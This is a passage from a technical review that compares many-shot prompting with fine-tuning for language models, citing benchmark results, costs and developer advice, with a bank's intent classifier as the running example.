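The way the researchers chose examples may have contributed to this result. TF-IDF ranks examples by their similarity to the new requirement, so the 160th is a worse match than the fifth, and larger sets are less relevant on average. The test suits anyone who retrieves examples for every query, and it suggests retrieving about 10 rather than 100. But the best number may differ for a bank that uses one fixed set for all messages.

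Tang and colleagues also had the models sort PROMISE into 12 classes. Gemma and the two Llama models got much worse as examples increased, the two GPT models showed no significant drop, and DeepSeek-V3 improved notably between 120 and 160 examples. When the researchers relabelled the dataset with nine broader classes from a newer industry standard, every model peaked with fewer examples. They attribute this to the new classes being closer to what the models learned in training, which would fit the distinction between recognising a task and learning one. But showing each class once also takes fewer examples with nine classes than with 12, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

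With 10 to 20 selected examples, Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 score of 95% on separating functional from non-functional requirements in PROMISE. The best fine-tuned model in the comparison scored 94%, as did a decision tree, a much older and simpler method, using hand-designed features. Many methods evidently do well on this task, and a short prompt was probably the least work.

### Translating code

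The largest experiment on this side of the debate tested translation between programming languages. In *When Many-Shot Prompting Fails*, Rafiei Oskooei, Cosdan and colleagues (2025) took 200 programs for each of the 30 ordered pairs of six languages. They had three Gemini models translate every program with 0, 5, 25, 125 and 625 randomly chosen examples, for a total of 90,000 translations.

Their main measure, Pass@1, counts a translation as successful if it compiles, or converts into a form the computer can run. Elsewhere, Pass@1 usually means that a program passes its tests on the first attempt. A program can compile and still do the wrong thing. In translations from C# to C++, 97% compiled, but only 641 of 2,887, or 22%, ran and gave the same output as the original.

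The table gives the percentage of translations that compiled. Each percentage has a margin of error of about ±1.25 points. Prompt lengths are averages for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Examples | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | Tokens in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 55.1 | 65 |
| 5 | 60.4 | 61.5 | 56.3 | 4,452 |
| 25 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 55.9 | 22,101 |
| 125 | 60.2 | 60.1 | 55.6 | 108,658 |
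| 625 | 56.4 | 57.9 | 54.8 | 556,218 |

Five examples gave the two stronger models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Flash, most of the available improvement. Going from 5 to 25 added 1.4 points for one and 0.3 for the other. Going on to 625 erased nearly all of the gain for 2.0 Flash and about two-thirds of it for 1.5 Flash. Examples barely changed Flash Lite's score, and its 1.5-point fall could be due to chance. The researchers describe a significant decline in all three models, which seems too strong for Flash Lite.

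Someone who measured only BLEU, a standard score for how much a translation's text overlaps with a reference program, might have missed this. Gemini 1.5 Flash got its highest BLEU score with the longest prompt, which had 625 examples, though the gain was tiny, from 12.1 with no examples to 13.0.

Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues also sorted each translation by the first thing that went wrong. A few examples greatly reduced compilation errors. With 125 or 625 examples, fewer translations were fully correct, and more of them crashed (runtime errors) or ran but gave the wrong output (functional errors). The researchers interpret this as a shift from syntax errors to errors in meaning.

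Their compilation figures complicate that account. If fewer translations compiled at 625 examples than at 25, compilation errors must also have risen again, from about 38% to 44% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. If crashes and wrong outputs also became more common, the share of correct translations must have fallen by more than the 5.4-point drop in Pass@1, so the harm to working code may be greater than the headline figures suggest. The researchers chart these shares but don't list the numbers.

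For Gemini 2.0 Flash, a translation with 625 examples cost about 21 times as much as one with 25 and was 3.9 points worse. Caching a fixed set of examples would reduce the difference in cost, but the larger set still wouldn't be worth paying more for, because its translation was worse.

The finding that performance peaks at 5 to 25 examples can mislead anyone with a different kind of task, though, because these examples average nearly 900 tokens each. The 25-example prompt is about as long as one with 800 bank messages, so in tokens its peak isn't far from the 750 examples with which Bertsch and colleagues' model came within 5% of its best accuracy on Banking-77. The next prompt tested had about five times as many examples and was about five times as long, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two changes made performance worse.

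### Replacing examples with a cheat sheet

If a long set contains useful information, it may be possible to keep the information and drop most of the examples. Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025), in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, had a model do this in three steps:

1. They gave it the full set of examples, with written explanations of the answers.
2. They told it to find the examples it considered hardest, and to write a short guide that would help with those and leave out anything easy.
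3. For each new question, they gave it the guide and two examples to show the answer format.

The model writes the guide only once per task. Every later request carries about as much text as an 8-shot prompt.

To test the idea fairly, Honda and colleagues needed tasks on which a long set of examples beats a short one, but they had trouble finding any among well-known academic tests. They tried MATH500 (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school-level word problems) and GPQA (advanced science questions). With GPT-4.1, accuracy was lower with 250 or 400 examples than with eight. The long prompts also led to more answers in the wrong format, which the researchers think explains part of the decline. If so, the scores somewhat understate how well the model was reasoning, and enforcing the format more strictly might recover some of the loss.

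They also ran Gemini 1.5 Pro on the same tests, with these accuracies:

| Prompt | MATH500 | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 examples | 86.3 | 94.5 | 57.1 |
| 400 examples (250 for GPQA) | 82.3 | 95.1 | 56.7 |
| Cheat sheet and 2 examples | 88.0 | 94.5 | 60.4 |

Only the drop on MATH500 looks like real harm, and it amounts to four questions per run on a test of just 100. For GSM8K, the researchers took the examples from MATH500, and the model already answered nearly every question correctly with eight, so adding more had little chance to help. Even so, hundreds of worked solutions brought no worthwhile benefit. Honda and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge these tests require and needed only a few examples to apply it.

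Longer sets did help on eight tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, but the researchers chose those tasks because GPT-4.1 did better on them with 100 or 150 examples than with eight. Its average accuracy was 87.1% with eight examples, 91.0% with the full set and 90.0% with the cheat sheet. The full set took about 42,000 tokens and the cheat sheet about 2,000. Choosing the eight examples closest in meaning to each question raised accuracy to 89.1%, about half the gain from the full set.

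On one of these tasks, judging whether a logical expression is true, the input for 100 questions cost $1.20 with 150 examples and about $0.06 with the cheat sheet. The longer prompt also took 288 seconds, compared with 159 for the cheat sheet. Both comparisons include the savings from caching, so a long set can remain expensive on a hosted model even when the server caches the examples.

Another advantage of a cheat sheet is that people can read and correct it. GPT-4.1's sheet did poorly on a task about pronouns, where the right answer is sometimes that the sentence is ambiguous. The researchers found a passage in the sheet that encouraged the model to settle such cases by common sense. After they deleted it and added an instruction not to use outside knowledge, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 89.7%. Finding the misleading examples in a set of 150 would have been much harder.

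The method supports sending a short prompt with each request, but not gathering only a handful of labelled examples. Someone still has to collect the 100 or more examples from which the model writes the sheet.

### An older benchmark and its critics

In 2024, much of the doubt about long sets came from *LongICLBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark on classification with many labels. It tested 15 models on six datasets with 28 to 174 classes. The shortest prompts had one example of every class and the longest had five, which took up about 2,000 to 50,000 tokens depending on the dataset.

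The hardest dataset was Discovery, where the model must choose which of 174 connecting words or phrases links two sentences. Nearly every model scored close to zero at every length. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 14.0% with one example per class and 2.8% with five, while a fine-tuned model reached 87%. On datasets about relationships between people or things, most models peaked partway through the range of lengths, though GPT-4-turbo kept improving.

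Bertsch and colleagues replied that models were already failing the tasks with this pattern when prompts were short. The reply is convincing for Discovery, because we can't tell how many examples are best for a task if the model can't do it at all. It is partly convincing for TacRED, one of the relationship datasets, because performance there starts to decline before ten examples, which is too early for length to be the cause.

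They also wrote that both papers found improvement with more examples on Banking-77, the one dataset they share. That is true of some models. Li and colleagues report that as the prompt grew from 77 examples to 385, the score of a Llama-2 model with a 32,000-token window rose from 30.2% to 77.2%, and GPT-4-turbo's rose from 73.5% to 84.4%. But the other three commercial models did worse with the longer prompts. GPT-4o dropped from 81.2% to 71.4%, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 82.2% to 70.4%, and Claude 3 Opus from 62.6% to 26.0%. The reply doesn't account for these drops, which are much too large to dismiss and occurred in models that could do the task.

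These falls are probably weak evidence about current models. The prompts had at most 14,000 tokens, which is short by today's standards, and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet levelled off instead of collapsing when Bertsch and colleagues tested it on a similar task. The falls also don't support using only a handful of examples, because even the shortest Banking-77 prompt in the benchmark had 77.

### How early the peaks come, and how far scores fall

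The table compares these results and adds one from *AdapShot*, in which a model's accuracy gradually fell, but only after 256 examples. Falls are in percentage points, from the best score to the score with the most examples. Honda and colleagues compared only two set sizes, so their entries show which size was better rather than where accuracy peaks.

| Study | Model | Task | Best number of examples | Most examples tested | Fall from best score |
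|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B | Sorting requirements (PURE) | about 5 to 20 | 160 | gradual |
| Tang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | Sorting requirements (PURE) | levels off | 160 | none |
| Tang and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Sorting requirements (PURE) | still improving | 160 | none |
| Tang and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Sorting requirements (PURE) | declines from the start | 160 | size not stated |
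| Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Code translation (compiles) | 25 | 625 | 5.4 |
| Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Code translation (compiles) | 25 | 625 | 3.9 |
| Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | Code translation (compiles) | 5 | 625 | 1.5 |
| Honda and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | MATH500 | 8 | 400 | 4.0 |
| Honda and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GSM8K | 400 | 400 | none |
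| Honda and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPQA | 8 | 250 | 0.4 |
| *AdapShot* | Qwen2.5 7B | Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 256 | 1,024 | gradual |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4-turbo | Banking-77 | 385 | 385 | none |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | Banking-77 | 231 | 385 | 9.8 |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Banking-77 | 231 | 385 | 11.8 |
| Li and colleagues | Claude 3 Opus | Banking-77 | 154 | 385 | 36.6 |

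When scores peak at 25 or fewer examples and the size of the later drop is known, the drop is at most 5.4 points and appears only after hundreds of examples. The large drops all occurred in 2024 models, after the prompt had passed 150 examples. The case for a short set therefore rests more on cost than on lower scores, since using 50 examples where 10 would do mostly wastes money.

The range of sizes that researchers test also affects the peak they find. On QNLI, one of the three datasets that Dikaios and colleagues used, Llama 3.1 8B did best with a single example. *AdapShot* reports that Qwen2.5 7B peaked at 256 examples on the same dataset. Both results may be right because the models differ, but a study that stops at 15 examples could not have found the second one.

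### What developers recommend

The companies that make the models generally recommend short sets. In 2025, Anthropic suggested 3 to 5 diverse and relevant examples as a starting point. The next sentence, which people often omit when they quote that number, was "More examples = better performance, especially for complex tasks." Anthropic's current *Prompting best practices* recommends "a few well-crafted examples" that resemble the real task and cover unusual cases.

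Google is more worried about harm, and warns in Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* that too many examples can make a model "overfit". Overfitting normally means that training has fitted a model too closely to its data. A prompt doesn't train the model, so Google presumably means that the model copies incidental features of the examples, such as their length or topic. It doesn't say how many examples are too many, and it gives no test results. It recommends experimenting and always including clear instructions so that the model doesn't have to infer which features of the examples matter.

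OpenAI's *Prompting* recommends combining few-shot examples into a concise block that is easy to scan and update.

All this advice is meant for people with very different tasks, many of whom mainly want to control the format and tone of an answer. A few examples are usually enough for that. The advice may not suit a task with 77 labels, where five examples leave at least 72 labels without one.

Newer tools make short prompts more practical for classification. Anthropic recommends giving the model a fixed list of valid labels through its tool or structured-output features, which constrain the form of the answer. The examples then don't have to teach the model the label names or the format. The long example sets probably helped the models Bertsch and colleagues tested partly by teaching them these things.

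A bank that wanted to use only a handful of examples could therefore list its 77 labels in the prompt, write a page of rules for the intents that people confuse most, and add a few examples of those intents. This would be cheap to run and easy to correct, but a person or a model would have to be able to put the bank's conventions into words. Honda and colleagues tested their cheat sheets only on reasoning tasks, so it is unclear how well a page of rules could replace examples of 77 overlapping intents.

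## The case for fine-tuning instead

People who favour fine-tuning would train the model on a thousand labelled examples instead of putting them in the prompt. They expect this to keep the prompt short and cheap, and they expect accuracy to keep rising with more data after a prompted model has stopped improving. Bertsch and colleagues' results partly support them, since full fine-tuning reached the highest accuracy on most datasets once it had more examples than a prompt could hold.

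In full fine-tuning, the model reads an input from the training set and computes the probability of the correct output. The training program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect that probability, then adjusts all the weights slightly to raise it. The program usually goes through the whole training set several times.

LoRA uses small added matrices as a correction to the original weights. It replaces a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix W with W + BA, where B might have 8 columns and A 8 rows. Training then sets about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. One copy of the base model can serve many tasks, each with its own small correction.

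### Early comparisons

In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) trained T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, on 20 to 70 examples per task. Their method rescales some of the model's internal signals and, like LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed. Across nine datasets, the tuned model scored 72.4%. GPT-3, which is 16 times larger, scored 66.6% with the same number of examples in its prompt.

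The comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from that of size, because the models differed in both. T0's developers had already fine-tuned it on a large mixture of tasks, and it scored 66.9% on these datasets with no examples at all. Tuning on the new examples added 5.5 points, and T0 would have matched GPT-3 without that tuning.

Liu and colleagues estimate that a query to the tuned model took over 1,000 times less computation than one to GPT-3, for two reasons. Leaving out the examples, typically 41 of them, made the input about 40 times shorter, and the smaller model needed about 32 times less computation per token. The researchers point out that storing the processed examples for reuse would have removed most of the saving from the shorter input, but GPT-3 would still have needed far more computation.

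*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared fine-tuning and prompting more fairly by using the same model for both. The study tested seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, on ten different draws of 16 examples. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether two questions mean the same thing. Fine-tuning and prompting did about equally well on test items similar to the examples.

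Mosbach and colleagues also used trick items that catch a model relying on shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another because they share words. On these items, fine-tuning beat prompting by 8 to 12 points for the models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the two methods tied after training on one dataset, and fine-tuning was 2 points behind after training on the other. Mosbach and colleagues still conclude that fine-tuning did better at that size. Their conclusion seems to depend on results where they used scores on the trick items to choose which version to keep from each training run, which someone without such items couldn't do.

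When the researchers increased the training set to 128 examples, the larger tuned models improved further. Prompting could not improve in the same way, because even 32 examples from one of the datasets exceeded OPT's context window. This gave tuning an advantage in 2023, but it is weak evidence about models whose context windows can hold thousands of examples.

### When more data helps only the tuned model

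Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, gave both methods more data. Their examples and test questions came from MagpieMath, a large collection of maths problems and solutions that a Qwen model generated. They ran each prompting experiment 20 times and made three comparisons:

- Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3-mini all improved with the first examples, peaked and then declined.
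- Two Qwen2.5 models with million-token windows, of 7 and 14 billion parameters, received up to 1,300 examples. Accuracy dropped sharply past 900, though the larger model held up better.
- Prompting with three examples matched fine-tuning on 5,000. With more data, the tuned model kept improving while the prompted one got worse.

The last result is the best-known evidence for fine-tuning when data is plentiful. But it is also strong evidence against fine-tuning with only a few hundred examples of a similar task, since three examples in a prompt would apparently do as well. Hu and colleagues recommend prompting when data is scarce and switching to fine-tuning as more becomes available.

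The maths problems probably favoured the short prompt. These models had seen a lot of mathematics in training, so they could rely on existing skill once three worked solutions had shown them the expected format. The description of the tuning comparison doesn't name the model, so its initial skill is hard to judge. A bank with its own conventions for sorting messages would need a model to learn something new, so tuning could overtake prompting much earlier.

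An artificial task gives a cleaner test of learning something new, because no model could have been trained on it already. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, used formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow made-up grammar rules. They gave 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, between 1 and 1,024 sample strings, either as fine-tuning data or in the prompt.

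Each model then had to distinguish new grammatical strings from strings with a single error. The score is the chance that the model assigns a higher probability to a random correct string than to a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. After fine-tuning on about 512 strings, all the models scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt instead, the average scores for each model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral.

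On most models, fine-tuning's lead over prompting grew with more examples, though prompting came close on Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 2 7B. Ghosh and colleagues also rewrote one language in different sets of tokens without changing its grammar. Changing the tokens affected prompting much more than fine-tuning, and prompting did worst with tokens the model had rarely seen in training. A bank that labels messages with obscure internal codes might have the same problem.

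Tuning had no such lead when the rules changed afterwards. In tests on variants of the language with one to five altered rules, both methods did well only on the closest variant. If the bank changes which messages belong to which intent, a tuned model may do no better than a prompted one, and the tuned model takes longer to update.

The models in this study had not been trained to follow instructions, and strings of digits are very different from customers' messages. Still, the results fit the distinction between recognising a task and learning one, since fine-tuning had a clear advantage on an unfamiliar rule.

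### Training on prompts that contain examples

Nothing forces a choice between the two methods. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, fine-tuned models on few-shot prompts:

1. They took one training example and put several others, chosen at random, in front of it.
2. They had the model predict every answer in the sequence and adjusted its weights to make the correct answers likelier.
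3. They repeated this with other combinations of examples.
4. At test time, they gave the tuned model a few training examples along with the new question.

They compared this with prompting alone and with plain fine-tuning, which trains on one question and answer at a time. The main test used three sizes of Gemma 2 on all 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, the collection of reasoning puzzles from which Honda and colleagues selected eight. The researchers set aside 100 examples of each task for testing, usually leaving 150 for the model to learn from, and ran each experiment five times. For prompting, they reported the result with whichever number of examples worked best, up to 100. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

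| Examples available | Method | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Prompting | 37.2 | 57.1 | 64.6 |
| 30 | Plain fine-tuning | 27.3 | 52.8 | 62.6 |
| 30 | Fine-tuning with examples in the prompt | 55.3 | 68.7 | 72.3 |
| about 150 | Prompting | 37.6 | 56.6 | 64.2 |
| about 150 | Plain fine-tuning | 50.7 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
| about 150 | Fine-tuning with examples in the prompt | 67.5 | 78.7 | 81.8 |

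With 30 examples, plain fine-tuning did worse than prompting at every size. With 150, it did 8 to 13 points better, because prompting gained essentially nothing from the extra examples. The combined method beat both throughout. Fine-tuning therefore overtook prompting between 30 and 150 examples on these puzzles, far fewer than the 5,000 that Hu and colleagues needed on maths problems to match prompting with three.

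The prompts contained no instructions, so the examples had to convey the whole task. This probably made prompting look worse than it would in practice. In one experiment, Bornschein and colleagues reversed the answers to a navigation puzzle. Adding a sentence that explained the reversal considerably improved the results of both kinds of tuned model.

The size of the advantage also depended heavily on the task. The researchers tried three other kinds:

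- On 11 language tasks, most with 50 to 100 examples, plain fine-tuning and prompting were within a point of each other for the two larger models. The combined method was 3 to 4 points ahead.
- On a parity task, the model read a string of 20 zeros and ones and had to write "Even" or "Odd" for each digit. The largest Gemma model got barely 2% of strings right with 300 examples in its prompt. Plain fine-tuning reached 100% with about 100 examples, and the combined method did so with about 30.
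- In translation from English into Kurdish and Bemba, the combined method gave small gains over prompting. In the other direction, both kinds of fine-tuning made translations slightly worse.

The researchers suspect that translation mostly draws on skills the model already has, and that training on a small set of examples can damage some of them. The parity task, by contrast, requires a simple rule that the model evidently doesn't learn from a prompt.

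Fine-tuning is difficult with small datasets because choosing settings, such as how many times to go through the data, usually requires testing them on examples that the model hasn't trained on. Bornschein and colleagues get around this by using each example first as a test question and then as training data. The combined method was also less sensitive to the settings than plain fine-tuning. With 150 examples, using the same settings for every puzzle instead of adjusting them for each lowered the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 1 point with the combined method and by 9.5 points with plain fine-tuning.

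Training only a LoRA correction worked about as well as changing all the weights. With plain fine-tuning on 150 examples, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 70.2% using LoRA and 69.7% when all the weights were trained. With the combined method, the scores were 78.9% and 78.7%. Bertsch and colleagues, however, found that LoRA lagged behind full fine-tuning on classification.

The combined method doesn't need a long prompt. On eight of the puzzles, the first example gave most of the gain, the next four or so added a little, and accuracy then levelled off or fell. Five bank messages with their intents would take about 135 tokens.

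Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*, report a similar pattern with fewer examples. With 10 examples of each BIG-Bench Hard task, Llama 3 8B scored 50.4% with prompting, 51.7% with ordinary LoRA and 57.8% with LoRA training that put the other examples in the prompt. On a test of academic knowledge with 16 examples per subject, a smaller Llama model scored 41.2% with prompting, 40.1% with ordinary LoRA and 43.6% when it trained with examples in the prompt. With so few examples, training on each one alone is apparently less effective than training with others in the prompt.

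Their own method reaches almost exactly the same accuracy without changing any weights. The model reads the examples once and stores their attention keys and values. Training then adjusts those stored numbers so that the model answers each example correctly, hiding each example's own entry while the model works on it so the model can't copy the answer. The method took at most half as long as the LoRA version, but it requires access to the model's internals, and the stored examples take up as much memory as before.

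Anyone who trains this way has to decide which examples to put together. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice on four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on translation, with up to five examples per prompt. When training prompts contained random examples, as in Bornschein and colleagues' method, the model gradually stopped using the examples in its prompt. Later, it gained little even from an example very close to the new sentence, and with such an example it did worse than a model trained without examples.

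When trained with only the most similar examples, the model learned less of the task itself, did worse when no similar examples were available, and became more inclined to copy answers from the prompt whether or not they fitted.

Training on a mixture of prompts avoided both problems. Some prompts had random examples, some had similar ones, and some had several random examples plus one that was likely to be similar. The researchers also added paraphrases of the sentence the model had to translate, paired with the correct answer. Models trained this way did well whether or not the prompt contained a close match, and the exact proportions mattered little. The mixture also did best on writing database queries. On that task, though, training on similar examples caused no harm when close matches were missing, probably because the dataset was too small to supply many close matches during training.

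This matters to a bank that expects to keep correcting its system. If the model can still learn from its prompt after fine-tuning, staff can add a newly corrected message to the prompt and benefit from it without another training run. Malu and colleagues didn't test classification, so the bank would have to check that this works for classifying intents.

### The cost of a million queries

A prompt's running cost depends on whether the server can reuse its stored work on the examples, a technique called *prompt caching*. Standard language models process text from left to right, so, as Liu and colleagues explain, what the model computes for the examples doesn't depend on the question that follows them. For caching to work, the examples therefore have to come before the new message and be identical in every request.

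The table uses 27 tokens per example and OpenAI's price for GPT-6 Astra, $10 per million input tokens and about a tenth of that for cached ones. It covers only the cost of the examples. The messages would add about $270 per million queries if they averaged 27 tokens.

| Examples in each prompt | Tokens per query | Cost per million queries without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, the same every time | 540 | $5,400 | about $540 |
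| 100, retrieved for each query | 2,700 | $27,000 | little or no saving |
| 1,000, the same every time | 27,000 | $270,000 | about $27,000 |
| None, after fine-tuning | 0 | $0 | $0 |

The cached figures assume the examples are always in the cache, which requires a steady flow of requests. The 20-example prompt may not qualify for the discount, because providers have often set a minimum length of a thousand tokens or more. A long instruction that lists all 77 intents would help it reach that length.

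A hundred retrieved examples cost the same as a thousand cached fixed ones. The retrieved examples also gave higher accuracy in Bertsch and colleagues' Banking-77 tests, so retrieval looks like the better value at these prices. Without caching, the cost of a fixed set rises in proportion to its length even when accuracy doesn't, as in code translation.

A tuned model replaces these charges with the costs of training and serving it. Training takes little computation. By the standard estimate that Liu and colleagues use, training takes about three times as much computation per token as reading. Ten passes through 1,000 examples therefore take about as much computation as the same model reading a 1,000-example prompt 30 times without caching. Trying all 15 combinations of settings that Bornschein and colleagues considered would raise this to about 300 readings, still a tiny fraction of a million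 queries.

Serving can cost much more. In 2022, Liu and colleagues put the price of half an hour on one Nvidia A100 processor at about $2. At that rate, keeping one running for a month costs about $2,900, however few messages arrive. Rental prices have changed since, so the figures below give only a rough idea of how many queries to GPT-6 Astra the same money would buy:

- about 105,000 with 1,000 cached examples
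- about 500,000 with 20 uncached examples
- about 3.5 million with 20 cached examples

Tuning and hosting a model therefore looks cheaper than using a thousand-example prompt even at modest volumes, but a short prompt is hard to beat on cost until the bank has millions of messages a month. Some providers also host tuned models and charge by the token, so the bank wouldn't have to pay for idle hardware. Many customers can share one base model because corrections like LoRA's are small. The correction that Liu and colleagues trained takes up 4.2 megabytes per task.

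These comparisons are between a small model and a frontier model, so most of the saving comes from switching models. A bank that already runs its own small model would save much less by tuning it, since cached examples slowed queries by only about a third in Xiao and colleagues' tests. That bank's main reason to tune would have to be better accuracy, or freeing the memory that the cached examples take up.

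Fine-tuning also takes more work to maintain. A LoRA correction fits only the model it was trained on, so moving to a new base model means training again, and probably choosing the settings again. A set of examples in a prompt is text, so the bank can try it on a new model the same day. It should still retest the number of examples, since the best number varies widely between models. Either way, the bank has to keep its labelled data and a reliable test set.

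Finally, customers can fine-tune a closed model only if the company that runs it offers the service, and companies often don't offer it for their newest models. The choice may then be between prompting a frontier model and tuning a weaker one. Bornschein and colleagues compared these options on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 76.6% when prompted with examples from the full training sets. The largest Gemma model scored 72.6% after plain fine-tuning on the same data, but 81.8% with the combined method. Tuning an open model can evidently make up for its weaker starting point, though both models are old and the gap between today's open and closed models may be different.

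## Which tasks and which models gain from more examples

The studies behind these three positions seldom tested the same model on the same task. Bertsch and colleagues had Llama-2 sort bank messages, Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues had Gemini translate code, and Hu and colleagues used maths problems. If long example sets help only with some tasks, or only some models can use them, the conflicting results could all be correct.

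Whether more examples help on a given task can depend on the model. On one of the datasets where extra examples barely changed the scores of most models Dikaios and colleagues tested, scores for the two smallest, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, rose. Researchers have to test many tasks and many models to separate the effects of the two.

### Twenty-one tasks and twelve models

In *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and 11 open models of 3.8 to 123 billion parameters on 21 tasks. They built a benchmark called ManyICLBench from this test. They started with prompts of about 1,000 tokens and added examples until the prompts reached 128,000 tokens, with very little instruction besides the examples. Each model answered up to 200 test questions per task, and they ran everything with three random seeds.

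The results differed by type of task:

- **Classification** improved steadily in every model. The exception was a dataset of emotions in Reddit comments, where scores fluctuated, probably because people often disagree about the right label.
- **Summarisation** of news articles improved slowly, and the gains shrank as prompts got longer.
- **Translation** stayed flat on average.
- **Maths** improved significantly only in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, and only when the examples included worked solutions. Qwen2 levelled off at 16,000 tokens, while Llama 3.1 kept improving up to 64,000.
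- **Science questions and symbolic puzzles** showed no consistent trend.

This supports the idea that the task explains much of the disagreement. But prompts of equal length hold very different numbers of examples depending on the task. Judging by the maximum numbers that Zou and colleagues list, 1,000 tokens hold about 42 bank messages but only two to five competition maths problems, and 16,000 tokens hold about 670 messages or 36 to 82 problems. Since 42 messages can't cover all 77 labels in Banking-77, some of the early improvement on that task probably came from labels appearing for the first time, as in Bertsch and colleagues' tests.

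### Similar examples or all examples

Zou and colleagues also asked whether a model needs the whole set or only the examples most like the question. For each test question, they removed the 10% of examples least similar to it and measured performance, then put those back, removed the most similar 10% and measured again. They call the average ratio of the two scores the *sample learning ratio*:

SLR = (1/7) × Σₗ [P_least(l) / P_most(l)]

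Here l is the prompt length, which takes seven values, doubling from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. P_least(l) is the score without the least similar examples, and P_most(l) is the score without the most similar ones.

Suppose a model sorts 80% of bank messages correctly without the least similar tenth of the examples, but only 64% without the most similar tenth. The ratio at that length is 80/64, or 1.25. If the ratios at the seven lengths are 1.10, 1.15, 1.20, 1.25, 1.25, 1.20 and 1.25, the SLR is 1.20, and the model evidently relies on close matches. If accuracy on geometry problems is 50% whichever tenth is missing, the ratio is 1.

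Banking-77, Clinic-150 and the 50-label version of TREC had high ratios. So did a puzzle about naming the shape that a line of drawing code produces, which is close to classification. Most other tasks were near 1. Removing similar examples can remove the only examples of the right label, so the researchers repeated the test, replacing the similar examples with dissimilar ones that had the same labels. The pattern was weaker but still present.

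They then sorted 16 of the tasks into two groups. Five mainly need similar examples, and 11 supposedly require learning from all the examples. The table gives average scores for four of the models.

| Model | Tasks | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 9B | Similar examples | 31.6 | 63.6 | 72.2 | 72.9 |
| GLM-4 9B | All examples | 40.5 | 40.7 | 38.9 | 39.1 |
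| Qwen2 72B | Similar examples | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2 72B | All examples | 48.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Similar examples | 38.8 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | All examples | 53.3 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 18.6 |
| Mistral Large 123B | Similar examples | 49.2 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 61.9 |
| Mistral Large 123B | All examples | 61.5 | 60.9 | 50.0 | 16.7 |

Going from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens added 28 to 37 points on the first group of tasks and at most about 3 on the second. The choice of model mattered most at the longest lengths. Scores for Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large collapsed at 128,000 tokens, while those for Qwen2 72B and the much smaller GLM-4 held steady. At that length, Llama often repeated itself in its solutions to maths problems. It also gave 42 as the number of ways to choose two things from nine, though it had correctly answered 36 with a shorter prompt.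 Zou and colleagues suspect that Llama's developers trained it too little on texts that long.

The second group's name, "all-sample learning", is a little misleading, because a ratio of 1 could mean either that the model learns from every example or that the examples hardly matter. Zou and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 70B by comparing prompts that kept adding new examples with prompts that repeated the ones from the 1,000-token prompt. New examples worked better for maths, summarisation, GPQA with explanations and two of the puzzles. Repeats did just as well for word sorting and the ARC school science questions, so the model apparently didn't benefit from more examples on those tasks.

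A further test supports Bertsch and colleagues' view that models classify by looking up matching examples. On Banking-77 and Clinic-150, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B were nearly as accurate with only the tenth of the examples most similar to the input as with the whole set. The difference disappeared at 64,000 tokens, where a tenth of the Banking-77 set is roughly 270 of 2,700 messages.

### When class names can replace examples

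*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) helps explain why an instruction that lists the labels can replace some examples. Performance dropped only slightly when the examples had random labels. It depended more on whether the examples showed the possible labels, the kind of input and the format.

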